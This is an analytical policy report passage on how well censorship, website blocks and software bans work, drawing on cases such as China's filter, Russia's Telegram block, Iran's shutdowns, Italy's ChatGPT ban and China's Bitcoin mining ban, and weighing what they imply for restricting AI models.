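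Hobbs and Roberts's Instagram sample consists of people who tag their location, who may not be typical users. It also ends about a month after the block, so it can't show how many people later stopped using Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 million and 16 million people kept using it, but they had to guess how often people post and tag their posts. The jump in VPN downloads is stronger evidence because it does not depend on location tags.

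The two studies are fairly consistent with each other. Chen and Yang's students had grown up with Chinese alternatives to the blocked sites and were not in the habit of using the originals. Instagram's users lost access to their friends and photographs in a day, and those who kept using it tended to have received more likes and comments. Roberts's theory of friction predicts that small inconveniences will deter most people, but in the Instagram case she found that they failed to deter about half.

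Before the Instagram block, friction seems to have worked well. Earlier researchers had estimated that 3% to 15% of Chinese internet users evaded the filter. Hobbs and Roberts roughly calculated that people in Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, were about 65 times as likely as mainland users to post on it on a given day.

A government would therefore probably find it easier to keep people from using an AI model that was never available than to take away one they use every day. Suddenly blocking a popular coding assistant or model repository would give many developers a reason to get a VPN, which they could then use to reach other banned models. But even the Instagram block drove away nearly half the active users in the sample, and a government that only wanted to reduce mass use would consider that a large success.

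### Russia after Telegram

In April 2018 Russia tried to block Telegram, a messaging service that had refused to hand over encryption keys. Telegram moved its traffic among addresses rented from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked millions of these companies' addresses, which disrupted unrelated businesses, but Telegram remained widely usable. Russia lifted the ban in June 2020.

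By then the government had begun building a better system. According to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), officials learned from the failure and passed a law in 2019 requiring every telecoms operator to install filtering equipment controlled by Roskomnadzor. The regulator no longer had to rely on each operator to carry out its orders.

In March 2021 the Russian government slowed Twitter nationwide to make the company remove activists' posts, according to *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025). *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) reports speeds of 130 to 150 kilobits per second at seven of eight test points. People can read short messages at that speed, but downloading a terabyte of model weights would take more than 600 days. Slowing connections could therefore restrict downloads of weights more than it restricts text.

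Russia has since blocked WhatsApp as well. Russians now need a VPN for foreign services but have to turn it off for some domestic ones. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who turns on a VPN to message friends abroad and turns it off to buy a train ticket, because the state railway's website blocks VPN users. She keeps a second phone for messages from clients. Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026) reports that the restrictions are pushing people towards MAX, a state-backed messaging app.

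Russia's budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion roubles for filtering traffic, and its digital ministry wants to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users. In September 2026, ten VPN services reported tighter blocking within one week, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026).

The blocks have not ended demand for foreign apps. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reported in October that WhatsApp's audience on Android phones had grown for the first time since the blocks began, and that Telegram's was growing too. The figures come from the analytics firm Digital Budget and do not show how many people had given up the apps altogether. Russia is much better at blocking than it was in 2018, but it is still spending heavily on it and has not fully succeeded.

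Other governments can buy this capability instead of developing it. In September 2025, more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company linked to Fang Binxing, who helped design China's filter. Journalists and human rights groups, including Amnesty International, found that Geedge had supplied filtering and surveillance systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. A small country that joined an AI treaty could therefore probably buy a national filter, though possibly from a company that also serves authoritarian governments.

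### Iran's shutdowns

Iran has shown that a state can cut almost everyone off from the internet if it is willing to. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) examines two national shutdowns in 2026. The first lasted from 8 to 25 January, during protests, and the second from 1 March to 26 May, during a war. At 86 days, the second was the longest documented in Iran. A scanning service outside the country detected about 935,000 Iranian computers before the shutdowns but only 10,000 to 11,000, about 1% as many, at the lowest point.

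Iran could block most of its international internet traffic because that traffic passes through a gateway run by a state company, whose routers discarded it. A country with many independent international connections would first have to get many companies to comply.

Iran's government had been more concerned about economic damage in 2022, when it cut mobile networks at night but left fixed lines running. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) write in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* that this was meant to reduce the economic and political damage. In June 2025, during a war with Israel, the government cut international traffic by about 90%, though millions of people kept some access. Aryapour (2025) reports in *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* that searches about VPNs rose by about 707%. This suggests demand for VPNs, but many of the people searching may not have found one that worked.

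Outside observers can easily misread a shutdown. During the 2026 events, between 80% and 88% of Iran's blocks of internet addresses still appeared in the world's routing tables, so the country appeared to be online to anyone monitoring only those tables. After each shutdown, the scanning service counted about 3.6 times as many Iranian computers as before, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the roughly 3 million extra to false replies from equipment at the gateway. Their methods could not measure the domestic network that Iran has built to keep running when international links are down.

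Full service did not return when the shutdowns ended. Aceto and colleagues report that traffic was at about 25% of its earlier level after the January shutdown. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that users in June described slower connections than before and said Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN. *Iran’s Internet Blackout Economy* (Aslani, 2026), published on an opposition site, reports that officials have acknowledged a VPN market worth billions of tomans, but a toman is worth so little that the figure is hard to interpret.

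Satellite internet could weaken Iran's control over internet access, because a Starlink terminal connects to a satellite instead of the state's gateway. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) quotes a deputy communications minister as saying that if Starlink became widespread, the state would have to cut off the country's electricity to stop people from going online in a crisis. A power cut could also stop a data centre from training a model once its backup supply ran out, which cutting international links could not do.

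### The price of blocking

A filter that looks for forbidden connections must inspect lawful ones too. Russia's filtering equipment lets a regulator filter traffic at any operator, and the government also plans to have the FSB, the domestic security service, supervise companies' internal networks. A democracy that installed similar equipment to block AI models would give later governments a tool for blocking newspapers.

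Governments can also use filters to steer people towards surveillance. Hoang and Feamster found that China Telecom, a state-owned internet provider, was redirecting some visitors to a fraud warning that urged them to install a government app. The websites that triggered the warning included Baidu, China's best-known search engine. Because the targets seemed arbitrary, the researchers suspect that the provider was opportunistically promoting the app rather than targeting fraudulent sites.

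The exceptions governments make suggest how much blocking costs their economies. Russia's 2017 restrictions on VPNs exempted companies that needed unrestricted access for technical reasons. China sometimes disrupts cheaper VPNs during political meetings but long tolerated many others, which Chen and Yang write was presumably because businesses depended on them. Iran's 86-day shutdown shows that a government in a crisis may accept much greater losses, but restrictions on AI research might have to last for years.

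Novak (2026) argues in *Iran Regime's Internet Restrictions Threaten Universities, Scientific Progress, and Young People's Future* that the restrictions have also damaged teaching and research and made internet access increasingly unaffordable for students. Novak writes for the same opposition site as Aslani, but the claim is plausible, since researchers everywhere depend on foreign papers, software and colleagues. A state that blocked a model repository to stop dangerous models would also block lawful ones that scientists use for translation or medical research.

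### Why researchers are harder to stop

Most people affected by a national filter have little reason to evade it, but AI researchers may need the blocked material for their work and have the skill to get it. They resemble the people who were already evading China's filter before the Instagram block, who tended to live in cities, know foreign languages and take an interest in technology. The students in Chen and Yang's experiment were also young and well educated, but most had no particular use for foreign news, so their motive was much weaker than that of a researcher who needs a certain model.

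Researchers may not have to evade the filter. Aceto and colleagues describe a separate international gateway that mainly serves Iran's academic and research institutions, though the state has censored and monitored it too. They also cite evidence that some Iranian networks have little or no filtering. Governments have good reason to make such exceptions, since scientists who can't follow foreign work fall behind.

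A government that wanted to stop AI research would still have to let other scientists use many of the same websites. A biologist might need a protein model from the same repository where a colleague wanted to get a banned language model. The filter could not distinguish their purposes, so the university would have to check what each of them downloaded.

Special access gives the state some power over the people who have it. The state knows who they are, can record what they do, and can take their access away. The threat of losing access might deter a professor with a laboratory to protect more than the filter itself would, but it would not deter someone who had decided to leave the country or work in secret.

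The size of the research community also makes averages misleading. If a filter stopped 97% of 10,000 researchers from obtaining a banned model, 300 would still have it. They could share the weights with the others on portable drives or over the domestic network, and a filter at the border would not detect either. A researcher who relies on a model hosted abroad, by contrast, has to get past the filter for every use, and a slow or unreliable connection would make that a daily nuisance.

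## Natural experiments with blocked websites and chatbots

Courts and regulators in democracies also restrict websites, usually a few at a time and on publicly known dates. Researchers can measure the effects of these restrictions more cleanly than those of a national filter, because fewer other things change at the same time. The most careful studies are about film piracy. Two other studies are about OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and Britain's restrictions on online pornography have provided a much larger test since 2025.

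### Comparing users before and after

In November 2014 a British court order made internet providers block 53 sites that offered pirated films and television. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, compared how often people visited paid streaming services, such as Netflix, before and after the block. People who had barely used the blocked sites went from an average of 1.5 visits a month to 2.2. The order can hardly have caused that rise, so streaming must have been growing anyway. The heaviest users of the blocked sites went from 1.0 visits to 3.2. Subtracting the light users' rise of 0.7 from the heaviest users' rise of 2.2, a method economists call difference-in-differences, gives a rough estimate that the block led the heaviest users to make 1.5 extra visits a month.

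The estimate is fair only if the groups were following similar trends before the block, which researchers can check. They can also rerun the analysis as if the block had happened a month or two earlier, when any apparent effect would have to be false. The estimate also requires that nothing else affected only one group at the same time. If Netflix had aimed an advertising campaign at heavy pirates that winter, the numbers would look much the same.

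Danaher and colleagues ran both checks. Before the blocking, the groups' use of paid streaming had followed similar trends. But heavy users were already cutting back on the pirate sites that the court did not block, so the researchers trust the direction of the estimated effect on those sites but not its size.

### One site, then 19, then 53

The study covers three waves of blocking. The first, in May 2012, blocked the Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in Britain with a reported 3.7 million users. The second blocked 19 sites in November 2013, and the third was the 2014 order. Each wave applied to six internet providers that together had 98% of the market. A company that pays volunteers to let it record their browsing supplied the data. It provided individual records for 24,620 people in 2014, but for privacy reasons it released only averages for ten groups of users in the earlier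 waves.

The table gives the changes over the three months after each wave. Torrent sites list small files that let users download from one another's computers, while cyberlockers store the films themselves.

| | Pirate Bay, 2012 | 19 sites, 2013 | 53 sites, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the blocked sites | down 80–95% | down 80–90% | down 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | torrent sites up | cyberlockers down, torrent sites unclear | down, size uncertain |
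| Visits to VPN sites | up from a low level | up from a low level | no clear change |
| Visits to paid streaming | no lasting change | up 8% | up 7–12% |

After the block, the most committed Pirate Bay users cut their visits to the site from 231 a month to 12 and raised their visits to other torrent sites from 80 to 103, replacing only about a tenth of the visits they had lost. Visits are a poor measure of downloads, since one visit can yield several films or none, but the block may have had more effect than its failure to help Netflix suggests.

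Danaher and colleagues considered two reasons why blocking many sites worked better. One was fear, since a big wave of blocks might persuade people that the authorities were serious, and the other was inconvenience. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but after losing 19 they may have to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it works and risk malware. Inconvenience fits the 2013 data better. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site, but the researchers found a fall only at cyberlockers. Some of the blocked sites were directories of links to cyberlockers, so without them people had trouble finding films that were still online.

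Removing the files can work even when only one site is targeted. After the authorities shut down Megaupload, a cyberlocker with more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%, according to an earlier study by two of the same researchers. But when the German link directory Kino.to closed, new directories replaced it.

Blocking one model repository would probably have the same result as blocking The Pirate Bay, since other sites can host the same weights. Blocking many repositories would inconvenience hobbyists more than a laboratory whose staff can ask colleagues where to look. Shutting down a repository, as happened to Megaupload, would come too late for a popular open-weight model.

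The gains for lawful services were also small. People affected by the 2014 order averaged 2.37 visits a month to paid streaming afterwards, so a rise of 7% to 12% means about one extra visit every four to six months. The raw averages don't rise steadily with exposure, since people who had made between 5 and 50 visits a month to the blocked sites increased their streaming by less than people who had barely used them, though these averages aren't adjusted for volunteers joining and leaving the panel. On a stricter statistical test, the 2013 rise in streaming narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.08). The research group receives unrestricted gifts from the American film industry's trade association, although the researchers say they worked without any oversight.

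### Whether the effects last

Three months of data cannot show whether people eventually find new sites. Later work by members of the same team found similar gains in India and Brazil. Lawful viewing rose by 8.1% and 3.1% after two waves of blocking in India and by 5.2% after one in Brazil, according to *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026).

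Marcus and colleagues, however, write that the practical effects of blocking tend to be "limited and short-lived". They also say that nobody has a reliable estimate of how long the effects last, so there is little support for calling them short-lived. Commercial interests may be involved on both sides, since the file name of their study includes Nord Security, a company that sells VPNs. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes another study that found only a marginal increase in television viewing.

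The film-piracy team's newest study complicates their own theory. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) examined where users went after Brazilian police closed MegaFilmesHD, the most popular pirate site in Latin America, in November 2015. Visits rose both to other pirate sites and to Netflix, according to TorrentFreak's *Research* (2026). Losing one site can evidently lead some people to use a lawful service, at least when police close the site for everyone and a VPN can't restore access.

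*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examines booters, sites that sell attacks that flood other websites with traffic to knock them offline. After the authorities seized a group of booter addresses, daily visits to those addresses fell from between 20,000 and 25,000 to about 2,500 in two weeks, and to almost none after a year. The operators reopened at new addresses but attracted only about 5,000 visits a day. A second round of seizures cut those visits by 70%, but this time traffic recovered within two weeks, probably because the remaining customers were the determined ones.

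### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used the ban to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban began and the four after.

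They found no significant effect on overall output. Users with newer accounts, whom they treated as less experienced, did slightly better without ChatGPT. On an average day about 23% of these users recorded some output, and the ban raised that share by about two percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. This may be because ChatGPT often wrote faulty code in 2023 and beginners were slow to notice. AI models are now far better at programming, so a ban today would probably harm programmers more.

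After Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for having tested many outcomes, the rise in beginners' output was no longer statistically significant on their main measure (p = 0.18), though the rise in accepted changes still was. The April 2023 version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, instead reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days. That figure covered only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only about 2.4% of these users made a release on a typical day. Broader measures of their output showed no significant fall. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure is out of date.

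The evidence on evasion is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how Italy would have looked without the ban. On the first working day after it began, Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points higher than this estimate, and the gap closed over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides its users' locations, averaged about 9% higher that week. VPN searches may have fallen because people had found a way around the ban, as the researchers believe, or because they had given up.

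Evasion also changes what the productivity estimate measures. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, points out that if some Italians kept using ChatGPT, a comparison with other countries will understate the effect of losing access. The comparison can still fairly estimate the effect of the ban itself, evasion included, which a government considering a ban also needs to know. This ban was mild because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so the ban probably held better in offices than at home.

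### Scientists without lawful access

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy looked for signs that scientists there used it anyway. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on human-written abstracts and abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, so that it would recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They then ran it on tens of thousands of preprints.

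By August 2023 the classifier found signs of ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries with lawful access. Over the whole period, preprints by scientists without lawful access were 7.9 percentage points more likely to show these signs in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points more likely in an archive that mainly covers physics, mathematics and computing. Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science. They describe a trade in approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy servers that began soon after ChatGPT's launch.

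It is believable that scientists got around the restriction, but the claim that it had no effect is much weaker. Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere did, because it helps people write in English. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found higher use where OpenAI barred access. But countries in this group, such as China and South Korea, differ in many other ways, and by the later months some Chinese scientists may have been using lawful Chinese chatbots that produce similar wording.

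The first months after ChatGPT's launch are a better test because it had few rivals, and they show no clear gap. In biology and medicine, the estimated difference was zero. In the other archive, ChatGPT use was 2.1 percentage points lower among scientists without access, against a baseline of about 5.5%. A real difference of that size would mean the restriction cut use by more than a third, but with only 2,220 papers the researchers could not distinguish it from chance.

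Detection is the biggest weakness. The classifier outperformed two popular detectors, but Bao and colleagues found that both detectors performed poorly. When only a few per cent of abstracts involve ChatGPT, a modest rate of false alarms could account for much of the total. If false alarms are more common in one country's English than in another's, they also create a false gap in measured use between the two countries. Liang (2025) estimates the share of AI-modified text from shifts in word frequency across many papers, rather than judging each paper separately. This is a safer way to measure a trend, but it cannot show which chatbot people used or how they got access to it.

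The study also applied its classifier only to abstracts, so it would count a scientist with lawful access as a non-user if she used ChatGPT for programming but wrote her own abstract.

### Age checks

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine sites that don't comply. By early 2026 the ten most popular sites and most of the top 100 had introduced checks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). Across 32 online services of various kinds, people completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

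Pornhub, the largest of the sites, says its British visits fell by 77% after age checks began. The BBC could not verify the figure, but its article *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* reports that Google searches for the site fell by almost half. Some of the fall in visits comes from British users who switched to VPNs and are no longer counted as British. Ofcom estimates cited in Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* put daily VPN users in Britain at about 650,000 before the checks, 1.5 million in mid-August and 900,000 in November. Most of the increase was gone by November, but about 250,000 more people a day were still using a VPN than before the checks.

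Others moved to sites that ignore the law. TechRadar's *The age verification effect* reports this shift without measuring it. The shift is important for judging the policy because the law fails to restrict visitors who move to unchecked sites. The British figures are also before-and-after counts with no comparison group, and Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* describes its own results as early findings.

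The United States should provide better comparisons, because its states acted at different times. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with age-check laws in force in January 2026. The Supreme Court upheld one such law in June 2025 under intermediate scrutiny, the test that judges applied to DeCSS. Pornhub's owner has withdrawn from many of these states instead of checking ages, much as Anthropic switched off two models instead of checking nationalities. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that some users may have moved to adult forums on Reddit, which the state laws do not cover, but it does not measure this.

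Age checks are more like a restriction on hosted AI models than one on model weights, because the legal duty falls on the site, and large companies mostly obey or leave. But frontier models have only a few close substitutes, compared with thousands for a pornography site, so people who lost access to the best hosted models would have fewer alternatives unless an open-weight model was nearly as good.

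### Who gives up

British piracy data suggest that blocks can deter heavy users as well as the casual users they are usually said to stop. After the 2014 order, people who had made more than 50 visits a month to the blocked sites cut their visits by about 82%, compared with about 74% for those who had made between one and five. The heavy users had a lawful alternative, a subscription for £6.99 a month. In a European survey that Marcus and colleagues cite, 43% of people who used illegal sources said that lower prices might make them stop. By contrast, Chinese scientists in early 2023 had no lawful service as good as ChatGPT, and many seem to have got access to ChatGPT anyway.

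Ordinary users would therefore be more likely to obey a ban on certain AI models if cheap, lawful models did nearly the same job. In Chen and Yang's study, students in Beijing mostly ignored a free way past the filter because they were content with what they had.

Unlike the users in these studies, a laboratory that wants to build a frontier model has no lawful product to use instead. The blocks in these studies worked by making a habit more tiresome, but a laboratory needs to download a set of weights only once, and it can assign an engineer to spend a week getting around the block. If the danger comes from a dozen such laboratories, a block that stops 90% of the public may not stop any of them.

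Losing users could still hurt a laboratory financially. The booter operators got their sites back but not most of their visitors, and an AI company that lost most of its paying customers would have less to spend on chips. This pressure would be strongest on a company that sells access to a hosted model in the countries imposing the ban. It would be weak on a company with a large home market, and weaker still if a government was paying for the training.

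## Observed effects of bans on running software

A ban on running a program has to reach the computers themselves, which may be in a warehouse or a spare room, whereas a website block acts on the connection between a user and a service. Two such software bans are well documented: China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining and the 2022 US sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides who paid whom. Mining is the better comparison for AI training because both use chips and electricity to produce a computed result.

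### China's ban on mining

Bitcoin has no bank to record payments, so computers around the world compete to add each new batch of payments to a shared ledger. They guess numbers, trillions of times a second, until one finds a number that fits a set rule and earns new bitcoin for its owner. Most of these owners, called miners, join pools that combine their machines' guesses and divide the winnings, so a miner's income depends on its share of all guesses worldwide.

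Most Bitcoin mining used to happen in China. In June 2021 the government cracked down on it, citing financial stability and energy conservation. The table shows China's reported share of world mining power before and after. The first two figures come from *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The next four come from later updates of the same University of Cambridge index, including those reported in CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). The last comes from Hashrate Index, an industry tracker, as cited in *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a Reuters story reposted by LexisNexis.

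| Month | China's reported share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 (ban) | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

China's share of mining had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the crackdown, as mining grew faster elsewhere, so the ban does not account for the whole decline. The reported share of zero is also almost certainly wrong.

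### Where the miners said they were

Figures for mining by country are estimates, because nobody counts the machines directly. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few large pools locate miners by their internet addresses, add up the mining power by country, and send Cambridge the totals. These pools account for about a third of world mining, and Cambridge assumes that the rest is distributed across countries in the same way.

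A miner who connects through a VPN appears to be wherever the VPN's server is. Cambridge's index gave Germany about 3% of world mining and Ireland 2%, although its researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. Disguised locations also distorted the figures within China, where one pool's data showed so much mining in Zhejiang province that Cambridge reassigned it to other provinces.

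The same weakness probably explains the apparent halt in Chinese mining over the summer. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) notes that miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining within one month. It suggests that many of them never stopped, but hid behind foreign servers early in the crackdown and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Miners earn more through nearby servers, because an answer that arrives late may earn nothing. The September jump may therefore reflect miners changing servers more than restarting machines.

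The network's total computing power is better evidence that the ban had some effect, because analysts can estimate it from how quickly the network finds answers, without knowing where the miners are. Miners measure this power in exahashes per second (EH/s), each a billion billion guesses a second. The total fell by about 70% from its level before the ban, to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. Figures for a single day are noisy, but this fall is far too large to be noise and shows that a great many Chinese machines shut down.

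By late December 2021, Bitcoin's global hash rate had recovered to 194 EH/s, almost its level before China's ban. Much of the growth was in the United States, where the hash rate rose from 43 EH/s in August to 71 EH/s in January 2022. The ban mostly moved mining abroad. That was good enough for a government worried about its own banks and power stations, but the same result would be a failure for a government trying to stop the computing everywhere.

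The Bitcoin network pays out about the same number of coins however many miners take part. When a ban makes some miners quit, the remaining miners each earn more, including anyone still mining secretly in China, which increases the incentive to disobey the ban.

### How much came back

China's share of Bitcoin mining was smaller in 2025 than in April 2021, but its estimated computing power was larger. The American figures imply a world total of about 188 EH/s in January 2022, which would put China's 21% at about 40 EH/s, close to what the index implies for June 2021, when the crackdown was under way. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* gives the United States 389 EH/s and a 37.75% share in 2025, which would put China's 14% at about 144 EH/s. In April 2021, China had 46% of a network of at most about 200 EH/s, or roughly 90 EH/s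 at most. Newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity, so China's miners may not be using more power than they did in April 2021.

These estimates still depend on internet addresses, but sales of mining machines offer a separate check. Canaan, the second-largest maker, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. An unnamed source told reporters that the share passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. An increase this large is hard to explain if the ban was still effective, although one company's sales can't establish how much mining takes place, and the share can rise because sales elsewhere fall.

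It is less clear whether China can't stop the miners or no longer tries very hard. Coinspeaker reports that new projects are under construction in Xinjiang, a western region with cheap electricity that the grid can't carry to other provinces. Both companies and individuals are involved. A building site is difficult to hide from local officials, so the revival may depend as much on officials tolerating the miners as on the miners hiding. If so, it shows little about what a determined state could do, but it is fairly good evidence that a state becomes less determined when an illegal business brings money to a poor region.

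### Following the electricity

Bitcoin miners need a lot of power, so the authorities can find them without inspecting any internet traffic. In the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, a miner called Bob described avoiding detection by using a VPN and not drawing too much energy "from a single spot". Cambridge adds that underground miners spread out over many small sites and use off-grid power, which electricity companies don't monitor.

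Small sites can together use a lot of power. The most efficient machines commonly on sale in early 2022 used about 30 joules per trillion guesses, so 40 EH/s (40 million trillion guesses per second) would have taken at least 1.2 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. If the Cambridge figures are roughly right, China was failing to find or stop that much illegal computing seven months after the crackdown.

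Kazakhstan had a stronger motive to act, because its grid was failing. Its share of world mining rose from 1.4% in September 2019 to 18.1% in August 2021 as miners arrived from China. Repeated power cuts followed, and the government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. Mining there fell from a peak of 27.3 EH/s in October 2021 to 24.8 in January 2022, only about 9%, and some of that was due to the power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown rather than enforcement. (A shutdown stops mining because miners have to send in their answers.)

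Iran appears to have been far more successful, but the data don't separate miners who shut down from those who used a VPN to hide their location. Reported mining there fell 94%, from 3.75 EH/s in August 2021 to 0.23 EH/s in January 2022. The same pools had just reported a 100% drop in China, where many machines had stopped but others had probably kept running in secret.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a public ledger that can store programs as well as payments and is kept by thousands of independent computers. Anyone who learns which account belongs to a person can see that account's whole history. Tornado Cash hides the link between the account that deposits money and the account that later receives it. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret key. The user later uses the key to withdraw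 the same sum to a new account. If 1,000 people have each made one deposit of that size, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing whose money was withdrawn.

In 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, the developers of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash gave up the power to alter or delete its pools. After that, the program would run for as long as Ethereum did.

The US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. Officials said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with the website and 37 of the associated programs. They also applied to innocent users, such as a man who had used Tornado Cash to give money to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

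*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses a public ledger that records every deposit and withdrawal in Tornado Cash's ether pools. The data run from January 2020 to December 2023 and include illegal use, which researchers can rarely count in full. They do not show where users lived, so Americans who stopped using Tornado Cash cannot be distinguished from foreigners who stopped, even though most foreigners remained free to use it.

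After the sanctions, average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, and their combined total stayed about 72% lower for the rest of the period. The number of new accounts making deposits fell by about three quarters. The study does not compare the service with an unsanctioned rival, so some of the long-run fall may reflect a weaker cryptocurrency market. But the sharp drop right after the surprise announcement is hard to attribute to anything except the sanctions.

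The sanctions did this without changing the program. The main websites went down, so users needed more skill to reach the pools. Some large exchanges, where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, refused transactions linked to Tornado Cash. Goldsmith thought enforcement would depend on local intermediaries like these, and they mattered even though the software was designed to work without them.

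Balances in Tornado Cash later recovered in part, but activity did not. After a rush of withdrawals, people left their deposits in for longer, and the average balance in three of the four pool sizes ended up higher than before the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues take this as a sign that Tornado Cash still worked. However, the average fell in the 100-ether pool, which held most of the money, and by their estimates the sum of the four averages fell by nearly 2,000 ether.

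 That baseline also includes 2020, when the pools were new and small.

### Nine in ten refuse

Someone also has to process every Ethereum transaction. Companies called builders assemble transactions into blocks, and proposers choose which block joins the ledger. The 12 builders in the study made about 79% of all blocks. If they had all refused Tornado Cash transactions, its users would have had serious trouble getting them processed.

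For a year after the sanctions, many of the large block builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. A trial judge upheld the sanctions on 17 August 2023, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including those transactions. Many of them had evidently delayed complying because of legal uncertainty, which suggests that companies that rent out computers for AI would also respond more to a clear rule than to a contested one.

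Tornado Cash kept working even though about nine tenths of the block-building industry refused its transactions. Titan Builder, which made about 10.6% of blocks, now handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that passed through the builders in the study. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if one block in ten is open to a transaction, the average wait is only around two minutes.

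Brownworth and colleagues regard this dependence on one company as fragile. They are partly right, because a government could have pressured Titan. But anyone can become a builder, and a much smaller one could have kept the pools in use, though users would have waited longer.

Researchers found that blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions carried lower fees than other blocks, and concluded that the companies handling them acted on principle. Indifference would produce the same pattern, because a company that never checks its transactions against a sanctions list will process some forbidden ones even if it has no objection to the sanctions.

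### The courts and the developers

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the software and won on appeal in November 2024. The sanctions relied on a law that lets the president block property in which foreigners have an interest. *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024) held that the software's unalterable pools were not property, because no one could own, control or change them. The ruling did not depend on free speech, as the encryption cases had. Willett noted that Congress could update the law.

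Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) calls the ruling's formal effect narrow. The ruling binds courts in only one region and left the sanctions in place for the parts of Tornado Cash that someone could still modify. The U.S. Department of the Treasury nevertheless removed all of Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, and its *Notice* (2025) told the trial court that the case was moot. According to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision*, officials cited the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raised.

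Tornado Cash's developers have fared worse. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024). He left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, by the DeFi Education Fund, which sides with the developers, says the court has not set a date for the hearing but may hold it in 2027.

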